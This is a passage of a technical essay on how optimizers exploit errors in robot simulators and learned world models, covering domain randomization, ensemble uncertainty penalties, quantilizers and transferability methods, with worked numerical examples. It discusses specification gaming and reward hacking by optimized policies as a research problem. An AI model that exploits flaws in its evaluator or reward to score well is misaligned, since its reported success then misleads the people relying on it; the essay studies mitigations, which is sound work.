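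His other experiment used a robot with a camera, which had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white square while lamps overhead flashed at different rates. The simulation specified only that a camera pixel reads between 0 and 13 when facing a black wall and between 14 and 15 when facing a white shape. The pattern of readings within those limits changed from trial to trial, and pixels facing the floor or ceiling could read anything. The real robot reached the triangle in 195 of 200 trials. Earlier controllers, evolved on the physical robot under steadier lighting, had been about 80% reliable and failed completely under the flashing lamps. The crude simulation seems to have trained controllers better than the laboratory did because it contained more variation. But Jakobi also used a different kind of network, after the original kind repeatedly failed to become reliable in the randomized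 simulation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variation.

### Eight legs and no randomization

A robot with eight legs and sixteen motors is much harder to simulate than a Khepera. Its legs can clash or push against each other, and its belly can drag along the ground. Jakobi pointed out in *Running Across the Reality Gap* that a robot that walks well does none of these things, so a simulation doesn't have to model them accurately.

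His simulation calculated the speed of each side of the robot by adding up the horizontal movements of its legs, giving more weight to legs closer to the ground. Unrealistically, even a leg waving in the air pushed the robot along slightly. But the fastest way to move was to press down the legs that moved the right way and lift the others as high as possible, which is also a good way to walk in reality. Penalties discouraged tipping over and dragging the belly.

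Controllers evolved in about 14 hours. On the real robot, they walked, turned away from obstacles and backed off after collisions, although Jakobi reports no measurements because the legs had no position sensors. He found that he did not need to randomize anything, so the result supports modelling only what a task needs but is not evidence for randomization. The simulation's large errors did no harm because the behavior that scored best in it also worked well on the real robot.

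### What an exploit has to earn

In reinforcement learning, varying a simulator from trial to trial is called domain randomization. Let ξ be a list of the simulator's parameters, such as masses, friction and motor strength, and let T_ξ be the dynamics they produce. The training program draws a new ξ from a distribution p for each trial, and the optimizer maximizes the average return:

J_DR(π) = E[ J_{T_ξ}(π) ], with ξ drawn from p

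An exploit that works in only some versions of the simulator now has to score high enough in those versions to make up for failing in the others. In the T-maze, a correct turn earned a bonus of 100 points. Suppose a controller could use the false wall to turn correctly in a third of the trials and had to guess in the rest. Its bonus would average about 67, while a controller that ignored the wall and remembered the lamp would get 100.

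Randomizing unreliable details works well when scores have a ceiling. Suppose there is no ceiling, and that proper walking scores 10 in every version of the simulator while a bug scores 1,000 in 2% of versions and nothing in the others. The bug averages 20, so the optimizer will choose it. Averaging is therefore weak protection against rare but enormous errors, such as bodies that explode and fly across the ground. Taylor and Massey's rule of stopping such trials would help more.

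Randomization also reduces the ordinary winner's error, but only up to a point. Suppose a controller's error has the same spread σ in every version of the simulator, and the errors in any two versions have correlation ρ. Averaged over K versions, the spread of the error is

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

If the versions' errors are unrelated, averaging over 100 versions cuts the spread of the average error to a tenth of a single version's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the spread never falls below half, however many versions the optimizer trains on, because averaging doesn't remove the error that all the versions share.

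### From a robot hand to humanoids

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a policy at OpenAI to turn a block in a five-fingered robot hand until it reached a requested orientation. Their simulator drove the finger joints directly, although tendons move the real ones, and it treated everything the hand touched as rigid. They thought a policy trained in this simulator alone was unlikely to transfer well, so they varied its physics at the start of every trial:

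| Quantity | Range, relative to its usual value |
|---|---|
| Size of the object | 95% to 105% |
| Masses of the object and the hand's parts | 50% to 150% |
| Surface friction | 70% to 130% |
| Damping in the joints | 30% to 300% |
| Strength of the motors' response | 75% to 150% |

They also added delays, slack in the motors, small random forces on the object and moments when the tracking system lost sight of a marker. Like Jakobi, they limited what the policy could depend on. The hand has touch sensors, but the policy did not receive their readings, because these also vary with air pressure and temperature and would have been hard to simulate.

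Randomization hurts performance less when the policy has a memory, as this one did. Friction and mass stay fixed within a trial, so the policy can estimate the object's weight from its first few movements and adjust. Without memory, it would need a single way of moving that suited every weight.

The policy did transfer to the real hand. Andrychowicz and colleagues credit randomization along with careful calibration, the policy's memory and the scale of the training, about two years of simulated experience per hour.

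A year later, the same hand solved a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out the sequence of turns, and the policy was trained to carry them out. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that widened the variation as training went on, making the environments progressively harder. The paper calls this automatic domain randomization and reports that it greatly improved transfer.

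Simulator accuracy still mattered with more randomization. In the 2018 simulator, the two outer joints of a finger moved by about the same amount, but on the real hand one bends before the other. Akkaya and colleagues added a simulated tendon and pulleys to reproduce this and fitted the model to recorded movements, which improved performance significantly.

*FADA* (2026) describes domain randomization as standard for humanoid robots. The policies in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) trained with random pushes, delayed actions and varying mass and friction. *AdaptManip* (2026), which trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to lift and deliver boxes, also varied each box's weight, size and center of mass. After a check in a second simulator, the policy ran on the real robot without further tuning. Successes like this show that the full training method can work, but not how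 much randomization contributed.

*HuMBLE* (2026) describes a case in which uneven ground was missing from the list of randomized details. Its policies for the Atlas humanoid learned to copy human movements, and some of them kept the ankles stiff. This caused no trouble in simulation, but the real robot often stumbled when its foot landed at an unexpected angle. After tests on the real robot exposed this weakness, the researchers fixed it by adding random bumps to the simulated ground. They introduced the bumps only halfway through training, so that the policy could first learn the style of the movements on a flat floor.

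### Errors that every version shares

Random variation would have broken one exploit from the early Khepera experiments. The controller that circled its room by always turning exactly ninety degrees needed every turn to be the same. Sims's twitching swimmers would have been harder to stop. In the spring example, the Euler method adds energy at any time step, so randomizing the time step in each trial would only have changed how much energy the twitching added.

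*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes this limit mathematically. Changing a simulated robot's mass or friction has the same effect as keeping them fixed and adding a torque, τ(s; ξ), at its joints. The simulator's equations fix the form of this function, so randomization varies only its parameters, ξ. The difference between the simulator and the real robot is also an extra torque, and randomization can reproduce it only if some choice of ξ gives the right function. If the simulator has no equation for springy joints, no combination of mass and friction will reproduce their effect.

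One test added springs to the joints of a simulated humanoid that had trained without them, then commanded it to walk at 0.8 m/s. Of three policies trained with ordinary domain randomization, two fell and the third did not move forward. Another method, which applies random forces during training, averaged 0.06 m/s.

Cha and colleagues' own method averaged 0.36 m/s. For each trial, it fills a small neural network with random weights, and the network adds torques that depend on what the robot is doing. The network is never trained. It only makes the physics strange but consistent within each trial, and the policy has to cope with different physics in the next one.

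They also tested the policies on TOCABI, a real humanoid that weighs about 100 kg. All the methods worked about equally well on the laboratory floor. On a soft gym mat 6 cm thick, the policies trained with ordinary domain randomization all fell, while those trained with random networks all stayed up. The ordinary policies may have been a weak comparison, since in the spring experiment they reached only 0.42 m/s even before the springs were added. Better tuning might have narrowed the gap, but it could not have made the simulator model springs.

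The random networks have limits too. They can add at most 50 newton-meters of torque at a joint, and their design assumes the simulator is right when the robot is still in its default pose, unpowered and touching nothing. They also change only forces, so a policy could still exploit other errors, such as one in a simulated sensor.

Training in several simulators is another way to vary the equations as well as the numbers. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained humanoid policies in three simulators at once and tested them in a fourth. The policies' success rate at copying human movements was 52.8% higher than after training in one of the three. The policies also ran on a real G1 robot.

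Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that a mixture of simulators is closer to reality than the best single one, but their experimental result is better evidence for the method. The proof assumes that some blend of the simulators is closer to the real dynamics than any single one, which is plausible if their errors point in different directions. If three simulators instead underestimate friction by 1%, 5% and 5%, an equal mixture underestimates it by almost 4%, and a designer would do better to use the first simulator alone. The proof also concerns a world that switches between simulators at random at every step, whereas each training run stays in one simulator.

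### Ranges that are too wide

Randomizing everything as widely as possible in response to these limits has a drawback, as a simple example shows. Suppose a robot walks at a constant speed, and falls and scores nothing if it exceeds the maximum that the floor's grip allows. On the real floor, that maximum is 1 m/s. The simulator draws the maximum at random from a range centered on 1 m/s, and the robot can't sense which value was drawn.

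If the range is 10% either way, the best speed on average is 0.9 m/s, and if it is 30%, the best speed is 0.7 m/s. The robot walks more slowly than it needs to because it also has to stay upright on simulated floors that are slipperier than the real one. With a range of 50%, the best speed goes back up to 0.75 m/s. Staying upright on the slipperiest floors would now require walking too slowly on all the others, so the speed that is best on average makes the robot fall on a quarter of the floors in the range. Including the real world in the range therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy will work there. If the real limit had been 0.7 m/s, which is within the range, this robot would have fallen.

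*FADA* says that broad randomization often makes policies overly conservative, and *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025) says that it often makes them less agile. With even wider variation, training may fail altogether, as it did for the first kind of network in the triangle experiment.

How widely a simulator can vary its details before learning suffers depends partly on the optimizer. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, PPO, a very common reinforcement learning algorithm, struggled when the simulator pushed the robot every one to three seconds, but two other algorithms learned quickly under the same conditions. A stronger optimizer can cope with more of the variation meant to hide a simulator's errors, though it may also be better at finding those errors.

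### Who decides what to vary?

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) object in *Crossing the Reality Gap* that Jakobi never gave a general method for choosing what to randomize, or how. They argue that a designer often has to find out through a lot of experiments and fine-tuning, which is the kind of work optimization is supposed to save. Their example is legged robots, where it is hard to know where to add noise.

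Jakobi had conceded part of this, saying that his guidelines were not a step-by-step recipe and warning that the unreal parts of a simulation can be subtle. For example, a designer may know only that a sensor reads between 0 and 13, but the program still has to return a specific number. If it always returns 7, a controller can learn to rely on that. His later paper gives seven steps, including separating the features that matter from those that don't, but it does not explain how to tell them apart. He also admitted there that the dynamics of successful behavior were obvious in advance for his eight-legged walker but may not be for many other robots.

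The objection is serious for exploits like those in the early simulators, because the researchers usually did not know about the bugs and would not have thought to vary, for example, what happens when two corners of a body collide. Random networks and multiple simulators partly answer it, since they can disturb behavior that the designer never thought about. Automatic widening answers less of it, because it addresses how much to vary the environment but not whether the simulator can represent the right kind of variation.

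Designers can also measure the robot. Andrychowicz and colleagues centered many of their ranges on calibrated values. *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* goes further and fits a simulated robot's motor parameters to data from the real one. The simulated robot gradually fell over with the default parameters, although the real robot walked. Fitting the parameters made it walk much like the real one. A designer who knows the real values more precisely can use narrower ranges, which should make the policy less cautious.

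But fitting can only adjust parameters that the simulator already has. The data also come from movements the robot has already made, so the fit may not hold for a new policy that moves differently. *WoVR*'s learned models had the same weakness.

### Models without a list of parameters

A learned world model has millions of adjustable numbers, but none of them corresponds to a physical property such as the friction of the floor. Changing a few at random would probably produce nonsense more often than a different but plausible world. Ha and Schmidhuber had one useful setting, the temperature, which made their learned model of the game Doom more random without anyone having to identify its errors.

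Random networks might carry over better, because Cha and colleagues' method needs only a place to add a disturbance. A designer could add a random function f to a learned model's prediction:

s′ = T̂(s, a) + f(s, a)

and draw a new f for each trial. This seems reasonable if the state consists of positions and speeds, since a small change to those describes another possible world. It is less promising for a model that predicts video. A random change to the pixels could be meaningless, or could merely alter the lighting, while the error that matters is that a missed grasp looks like a success. Cha and colleagues worked only with physics simulators, so this extension is speculative.

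Researchers can also train several networks on the same data and switch between them, but the networks' errors may be strongly correlated. If the data contain few missed grasps, all of the networks may wrongly predict that a missed grasp will succeed. In the formula for averaged errors, ρ would then be high, and adding more networks would do little to reduce the error.

Withholding unreliable inputs, as with the robot hand's touch sensors, doesn't require a list of physical parameters. Denying the Doom controller access to the dream network's memory might have made exploitation harder, but it would also have removed useful information about how the game was moving.

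Formal models are easier to vary because people define their quantities explicitly. A verifier can try to prove that a system is safe across a whole set of models, such as those covering every friction value between two limits. The set still omits anything its writers did not think to include.

Minimal simulations also require a designer to decide what a task depends on, which may be the hardest part to carry over to AI systems. For the T-maze, Jakobi chose the corridor walls, the wheels and a lamp. He thought the method could handle complex robots and complex behavior, provided that the underlying interactions with the world were simple enough to model. An AI system with a broad range of tasks would interact with the world in far more ways than his robots did, and its designers would be much less likely to list them all.

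## Can an optimizer be kept where its model is reliable?

Randomization works only if a designer can guess which details of a simulator are unreliable. With a learned model, the designer has some indication, because the model is usually least accurate in situations where it had few training examples. The designer can lower the scores of policies that lead to those situations. The designer can also limit the search, which doesn't require knowing where the model is wrong. Both methods can reduce exploitation, but an optimizer can also exploit errors in the estimate of reliability, and a limited search misses unusual solutions that would have worked.

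### Several models instead of one

In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) trained policies inside learned models of six simulated bodies and found that the usual precautions against overfitting were not enough. Those precautions make a model accurate in situations like those in its data, but policy training steers toward situations where data are scarce. When the model was a single network, a simulated swimmer's predicted return rose by the end of each round of training while its real return fell.

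Their remedy was an ensemble, a set of networks trained to predict the same thing from the same data. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order in which they saw the data. Such networks move toward the same answer where data are plentiful and tend to disagree where data are scarce, so their disagreement can be used to estimate epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from lack of data.

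At each imagined step, a randomly chosen network predicted the next state, which made it harder for a policy to rely on any one network's mistakes. Results improved as the ensemble grew from one network to 20. Averaging the networks' predictions did not prevent overfitting, perhaps because the average is also a fixed model that a policy can exploit.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) built a planner called PETS on an ensemble of five networks. Each network also predicted how much an outcome varies by chance, a variation that more data cannot reduce. Chua and colleagues warned that this predicted variance takes arbitrary values far from the data, so it cannot replace disagreement between networks.

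*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) describes the PETS planner as an evolutionary search over action sequences. The planner scores each sequence by its average reward across an ensemble of networks, with no penalty for disagreement. If four of five networks rate a sequence at 0 and the fifth wrongly rates it at 50, its average is 10, so the planner ranks it above a sequence that all five correctly rate at 6.

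### Charging for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, added such a penalty for policies that learn only from recorded data. The optimizer maximizes a reduced reward,

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets how much each unit of estimated error costs.

Suppose an exploit is worth 10 in the model but 2 in reality, while an ordinary policy is worth 6 in both. Over a rollout, u adds up to 4.5 for the exploit and 0.25 for the ordinary policy. With λ = 2, the exploit scores 10 − 9 = 1 and the ordinary policy scores 6 − 0.5 = 5.5, so the optimizer now chooses the ordinary policy.

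The guarantee behind this method depends on u being at least as large as the model's true error in every state and for every action. λ must also be large enough to cover the return that such an error can cost. Let U(π) be the discounted total of u that a policy collects in the model, and let J̃(π) = J_T̂(π) − λU(π) be its penalized score. On these assumptions, J̃ never exceeds the real return. If π̂ is the policy with the highest penalized score, then for any other policy π

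J_T(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π) ≥ J_T(π) − 2λU(π)

The first step holds because J̃ never overestimates the real return, and the second because π̂ has the highest J̃. The last step holds because the model may underestimate π's return by up to λU(π), and the penalty then subtracts the same amount again. The chosen policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that stays where the model is accurate. In the example, its real return must be at least 6 − 2 × 2 × 0.25 = 5.

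Meeting these assumptions would require a large penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and u measures misplaced probability, the theory sets λ at γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99. One percent of misplaced probability then lowers the reward for a step by 0.99, almost the maximum possible reward. Yu and colleagues instead treated λ as a setting to tune. For u they used the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicted, and they acknowledged that this choice "lacks theoretical guarantees". Chua and colleagues had called the same quantity arbitrary in regions far from the data. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that later researchers tried other ensemble measures in its place.

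Even so, the penalized method outscored the same kind of training without a penalty on 11 of 12 standard datasets. Some of that gain may be unrelated to model errors, because in the edge-of-reach experiments such penalties also happened to correct faulty value estimates.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) replaced the gradual penalty with a cutoff. It divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. When a policy enters an unknown pair, the imagined episode moves to a halt state, where the reward is −κ at every step from then on. An exploit that depends on an unknown pair therefore gets none of the reward that would have followed.

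The guarantee for this method requires that the model's error be at most α wherever the detector labels a situation "known". A policy's score in the pessimistic model can then exceed its real return by at most an amount that depends on α, the horizon and any error in the starting states. This requirement is weaker than the simulation lemma's, because the worst-case error is now taken only over known situations. A simulator that mishandled one kind of collision could still have a useful guarantee if the detector marked those collisions as unknown. In practice, Kidambi and colleagues trained four networks and set a threshold on the largest disagreement between any two, which does not guarantee any bound on the model's error in the situations labeled known.

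The cutoff worked well in tests that used a physics simulator in place of reality. Without the cutoff, policies for three of the four simulated bodies could deteriorate quickly after a few hundred training steps. Real returns rose almost steadily when it was used, and the pessimistic score never exceeded them by much.

Researchers still use both designs. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a MOPO-style penalty to policies for physical robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cuts off rollouts in unreliable regions and shows that this is equivalent to planning in a pessimistic model like MOReL's.

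### Scoring imagined video

An ensemble of large video models would be expensive. Chen and colleagues instead trained a separate network to judge the output of one video model. For every eight predicted frames, this network gives a hallucination score H between 0 and 1. It learned from recorded robot actions, by comparing the predicted video with what the camera had actually shown. The comparison covered appearance, depth and motion, along with a general measure of image quality. During policy training, the score softens the reward:

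R̂ = (1 − αH)R

With α = 0.3, success rates after 200 training steps in the simulated LIBERO tasks were:

| Task set | Without the hallucination score | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 64.0% | 61.6% |

The Goal tasks needed a stronger penalty, and setting α = 1 raised their success rate to 66.2%. The best strength evidently varies between tasks, and Chen and colleagues found it by testing the trained policies in LIBERO rather than by using the imagined video. On the physical G1 humanoid, a similar method without the score had only three fewer successes in 40 trials, which could easily be luck.

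The score agreed well with human judgment on 50 short clips, 18 of which people had labelled as hallucinated. Given one hallucinated and one accurate clip, it ranked them correctly about 94% of the time. Image quality alone ranked them correctly only 31% of the time, worse than guessing, so the hallucinated clips tended to look better than the accurate ones.

Softening the reward is a mild form of pessimism. At α = 0.3, even a completely hallucinated success keeps 70% of its reward, while an honest failure earns little or nothing. In the earlier example, the exploit worth 10 would still score at least 7, more than the honest policy's 6.

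### Exploiting the uncertainty estimate

An uncertainty penalty changes which model errors the optimizer exploits. Without one, search favors policies with a large error e(π), the amount by which the model overrates them. Subtracting a penalty λU(π) shifts the search toward policies with a large e(π) − λU(π), whose errors the uncertainty estimate U misses. There are usually fewer of these errors, so penalties help, but a stronger search can still find them.

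In the rare-bug example, one candidate in 10,000 triggered the bug, so a search over 10,000 candidates would probably find it. If an uncertainty estimate catches 99% of those cases, only one candidate in a million triggers the bug undetected. The same search then has about a 1% chance of finding such a candidate, but a search over a million has a 63% chance.

Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, 2026) measured how well two learned models' uncertainty matched their errors on a task where a G1 humanoid grasps a box by its handle and lifts it. For each of 64 recorded trajectories that neither model had trained on, they generated eight predictions and compared their spread with their error. The ratio of spread to error would be about 1 if the two matched. It was 0.665 for the larger model and 0.275 for the smaller one, which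 they call "confidently wrong". Policies trained with only the smaller type of model failed in all 30 real trials, ten on each of three robots.

Suppose the uncertainties in the earlier example matched the true errors, but the estimates were only a fraction of their size. If the estimates are 66.5% of the true errors, the exploit scores 4.0 and the honest policy 5.7, so the penalty still keeps the optimizer from choosing the exploit. At 27.5%, the exploit scores 7.5 and the honest policy 5.9, so the optimizer chooses the exploit again.

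The ratio of 0.275 is an average over recorded movements. It is probably higher for some behaviors and lower for others, and an optimizer will tend to favor behaviors for which it is low. No single λ corrects for this variation. Making λ 3.6 times larger would work only if the model underestimated its errors by the same factor for every behavior. A model that is well calibrated on recorded data may still underestimate its errors on the behaviors an optimizer favors. Ensembles have the same problem when their networks share an error.

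The larger model was also exploited. In one imagined rollout, the humanoid moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and pulled the box in with an "invisible force". Amigo and colleagues did not penalize uncertainty during training, so it is unclear whether a penalty would have prevented these exploits. They repaired the model with new data from the real robot.

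### Stopping early and staying close

Another way to limit exploitation is to stop the search before it finds the worst errors. Kurutach and colleagues checked their policy after every five updates and ended the round when fewer than 70% of the networks predicted an improvement. Checking with a single network was not enough, because it repeated the mistakes it had made during training. Stopping after a fixed number of updates also worked well, but only with the right number, which varied between tasks. Experiments with robot swarms and video models suggest using real trials to decide when to stop.

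Many offline methods instead penalize a policy for differing from the one that collected the data. This keeps the policy in familiar situations but does not necessarily prevent exploitation. In *PlayWorld*, exploitation occurred even when training could only steer an existing policy.

### Choosing at random from the top

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a way to limit search that comes with a guarantee. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D of behavior that people trust, such as human demonstrations. It ranks this behavior by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks, it comes closer to picking the highest-scoring behavior in the distribution. Carey (2019) analyzed and tested the method in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*

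Picking from the top fraction multiplies the probability of each policy there by 1/q and reduces the probability of all others to zero. (A policy right at the cutoff gets a smaller increase.) If Q(π) is the probability that the quantilizer picks π, then Q(π) ≤ D(π)/q. Now let c(π) be the harm a policy does, which is never negative. The expected harm is

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(π)c(π) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(π)c(π) = E_D[c]/q

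so it is at most 1/q times the expected harm of the base distribution.

Suppose one demonstration in 10,000 breaks a $50,000 robot, for an expected cost of $5. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected cost of at most $500. A maximizer could break the robot every time if the model gave the destructive behavior the highest score.

This bound doesn't depend on the model's accuracy or on any estimate of its uncertainty. It also applies when "harm" means the amount by which the model overrates a policy. In the rare-bug example, a quantilizer would do as follows:

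| Fraction q | Chance of picking the exploit | Average real value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1.9 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 2.2 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 0.0 |

Choosing the best of n random draws from D has a similar guarantee, because a policy π can be chosen only if it is drawn, which happens with probability at most nD(π). Trying 100 candidates therefore multiplies expected harm by at most 100. Stopping evolution early does not give the same guarantee, because later candidates are altered copies of earlier winners instead of fresh draws from D.

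The guarantee requires a base distribution safe enough that its expected harm is still acceptable when multiplied by 1/q. The quantilizer must also choose whole policies or plans. If it chooses separately at each step, the factors can multiply, so ten steps with q = 0.1 could make a harmful sequence up to ten billion times as likely. Carey adds that the score must err mainly by overrating behavior. If it can also badly underrate good behavior, either imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee.

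Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty rewards, using networks that learned to imitate the top-scoring human demonstrations. The quantilizers did better than full optimization on all three. On a hopping task, imitating the top 1% also did substantially better than imitating all the demonstrations, but on a driving task and a pinball game, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitating all of them. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee, but it had just 380 demonstrations. The top 10% would be only 38 demonstrations, which may explain the poor result.

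These experiments involved reward hacking, not errors in a world model, but the bound applies to both. Carey notes that other researchers had independently arrived at the same idea for planning with learned models.

### The price of caution

Pessimism can discard good behavior. On one dataset for a simulated hopping robot, half of it from a fully trained policy, copying the data scored 111.9. Optimization inside a learned model scored 56.0, and adding Yu and colleagues' penalty reduced this to 23.7. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance even when the data contain it. This loss is not inevitable, since Kidambi and colleagues' cutoff scored 108.7 on the corresponding dataset.

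The results of a pessimistic method depend heavily on its data. Kidambi and colleagues trained their method on two datasets of the same size, one from a partly trained policy and one from a policy that acted at random. For the simulated cheetah, real returns were 6,028 with data from the partly trained policy and 2,698 with the random data. They also proved that if the best policy visits situations missing from the data, no offline method is guaranteed to match it.

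Pessimism still allows some novelty. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run and used them to train a policy to jump. The best recorded attempt would have scored 1,809 on the new task, while the trained policy scored 4,017. The model generalized from running to movements that were not in the data, so the penalty did not rule them out.

A quantilizer is much more restrictive, because it limits discoveries and exploits equally. If only one demonstration in a billion contains an excellent new solution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose it with a probability of at most one in ten million. Both pessimism and quantilization suit a designer who wants a more reliable version of familiar behavior. They are poorly suited to problems where nobody knows what a good solution looks like and strong search is therefore needed.

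A designer can also use an uncertainty estimate to decide where to repair the model. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing people pairs of imagined rollouts and asking which looks more physically realistic. The method starts the rollouts from states where an ensemble of networks disagrees most. In ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when starting states were chosen evenly. However, a program made the comparisons instead of people, and the method still gives the lowest priority to predictions that all the networks get wrong in the same way.

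## How should scarce real-world tests be spent?

An optimizer can run thousands of trials in a simulator for every trial on a real robot, so the real trials have to be chosen well. Roboticists have used them either to learn where the simulator can be trusted and limit the search to those areas, or to correct the simulator. Learning where to trust it seems to take fewer real trials, but correcting it can let the optimizer use behaviors that the simulator used to get wrong. For both purposes, most real trials should probably go to controllers that the optimizer currently prefers.

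### Learning where a simulator can be trusted

Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux developed the transferability approach for simulators that are accurate for some behaviors and badly wrong for others. Transferability is how closely a controller's real behavior matches its simulated behavior. The approach estimates transferability for the whole population from a few real tests, then uses evolution to search for controllers that score well in simulation and are also likely to behave the same way in reality.

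Mouret and colleagues showed this on a four-legged robot with eight motors. Each motor swung back and forth in a regular wave, and evolution could change only two numbers, which set the joints' resting angles and the size of the swing. Fitness was the distance covered in ten seconds. When evolution used only the simulator, the best controllers averaged 1,294 mm in simulation but only 411 mm on the real robot.

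With only two numbers to vary, they could map every combination, using 5,500 trials on the real robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one. The high-scoring areas of the two maps overlapped around a single peak, where many controllers covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and on the real robot, about as far as hand-tuned gaits. The simulator was good enough to find a decent gait, as long as evolution avoided the other peaks.

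The approach itself needs only about ten real tests per run. Evolution works on 40 controllers for 200 generations in simulation. Every 20 generations, the program picks the controller that differs most from the rest of the population, runs it on the robot and records the disparity between its real and simulated paths. It then estimates the disparity of every other controller as a weighted average of the results so far:

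d̂ = Σ (dᵢ/rᵢ²) / Σ (1/rᵢ²)

Here dᵢ is the disparity measured in test i, and rᵢ is the distance between the simulated behaviors of the new controller and the controller in test i. Three numbers described behavior: the distance covered, the average height of the body and its final heading. Suppose one tested controller had a disparity of 0.1 and another had 0.9, and a new controller is at distance 1 from the first and 2 from the second. The weights are 1 and 1/4, so the estimate is (0.1 + 0.225)/1.25 = 0.26.

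Selection has two objectives, high simulated fitness and low estimated disparity. One controller outranks another only if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. Unlike an uncertainty penalty, this method doesn't require the designer to decide in advance how much fitness a unit of disparity is worth. The designer makes that trade-off at the end by setting a transferability threshold, and the program returns the controller with the best simulated score among those above it.

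Mouret and colleagues argue for using a handful of real trials to learn where a simulator fails, rather than to learn real fitness directly. Predicting fitness from so few trials, they argue, amounts to rediscovering the laws of motion, whereas many untrustworthy behaviors are easy to recognize. For example, simulated robots often leap unrealistically after hitting the ground, and a limit on body height is enough to rule out those leaps. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis add that some effects can't be corrected in a given simulator. If it has no equations for air resistance, 20 trials won't supply them, but the trials may show which movements depend on air resistance.

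The results support this argument. Mouret and colleagues ran the transferability approach and several alternatives at least ten times each, and the approach's controllers travelled significantly farther on the real robot than any of the others. Evolving controllers directly on the robot did worse, even with 20 tests. Models that predicted real fitness from scratch did not significantly improve on direct evolution. Adjusting the best simulated controller on the robot in ten small steps helped, but the final gaits were still much worse than those from the transferability approach. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis report that simulated and real distances differed by less than 10% for good gaits found with the transferability approach, compared with more than 100% for the best controllers from simulation alone. A second experiment, with an e-puck robot in a maze modelled on Jakobi's T-maze, gave similar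 results.

The walking task was easy, as Mouret and colleagues acknowledge, with two numbers to set and many good solutions. The approach also missed both the best simulated gait and the best real gait, each of which covered about 1,500 mm. The search will disfavor any gait that the simulator predicts inaccurately, however well it works on the real robot.

The disparity estimate also has weaknesses. In the example above, a controller very far from both tests would get an estimate of about 0.5, the plain average, even though nobody would know how it behaved. An estimate can't exceed the largest disparity measured so far, either. An optimizer could therefore still exploit a new error until a test landed near it, so it makes sense to test unusual controllers. But disparities are measured on the real robot, so they can reveal errors that every model in an ensemble shares.

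### Walking with a broken leg

In *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013) applied the approach to a harder problem. A six-legged robot with 18 motors had to find a new way to walk after it lost a leg, broke one or had a motor fail. Its simulator still modeled the intact robot, so the damage added to the simulator's errors.

Evolution adjusted 24 controller parameters over 1,000 generations of 100 controllers. It selected for simulated distance, estimated transferability, and difference from the rest of the population. The last helps keep the search from settling too early. Every 40 generations, the damaged robot ran a randomly chosen controller from the population for three seconds, while an onboard camera measured how far it walked. A learning algorithm then used each controller's simulated pattern of foot contacts to predict the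 error in its simulated distance. Gaits that depended on the broken leg behaved very differently in reality than in simulation, so the search moved toward gaits that did not depend on it, without identifying what was broken.

The whole process took 25 real tests and about 20 minutes. Koos and colleagues report substantially better gaits than with two methods that learned by trial and error on the robot, or with an earlier method that used real tests to repair the simulator. This is the most direct comparison between mapping a simulator's limits and repairing it. But Koos and colleagues invented the mapping method, and the problem suited it. A six-legged robot has many gaits that make little use of any one leg, but the search would fail on a task that can only be done with the damaged part.

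The rule for choosing which controller to test seems to have mattered little. In preliminary experiments, other rules did no better than picking at random from the population. Even random picks concentrate on relevant controllers, because the population keeps moving toward those that score well.

Adding noise to the simulator, as Jakobi had done, would have been less practical here. Koos and colleagues point out that a designer would have to anticipate most of the possible damage to know what to vary.

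Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis describe another way to use real tests without changing the simulator. A search in simulation first found thousands of different gaits for an intact six-legged robot. After the robot was damaged, a second algorithm tried some of them in reality, using each result to choose the next. About a dozen tests were enough to find a good gait for every kind of damage tested. The simulator only had to supply a varied collection that included some good gaits, and did not have to identify the best one.

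### Repairing the simulator

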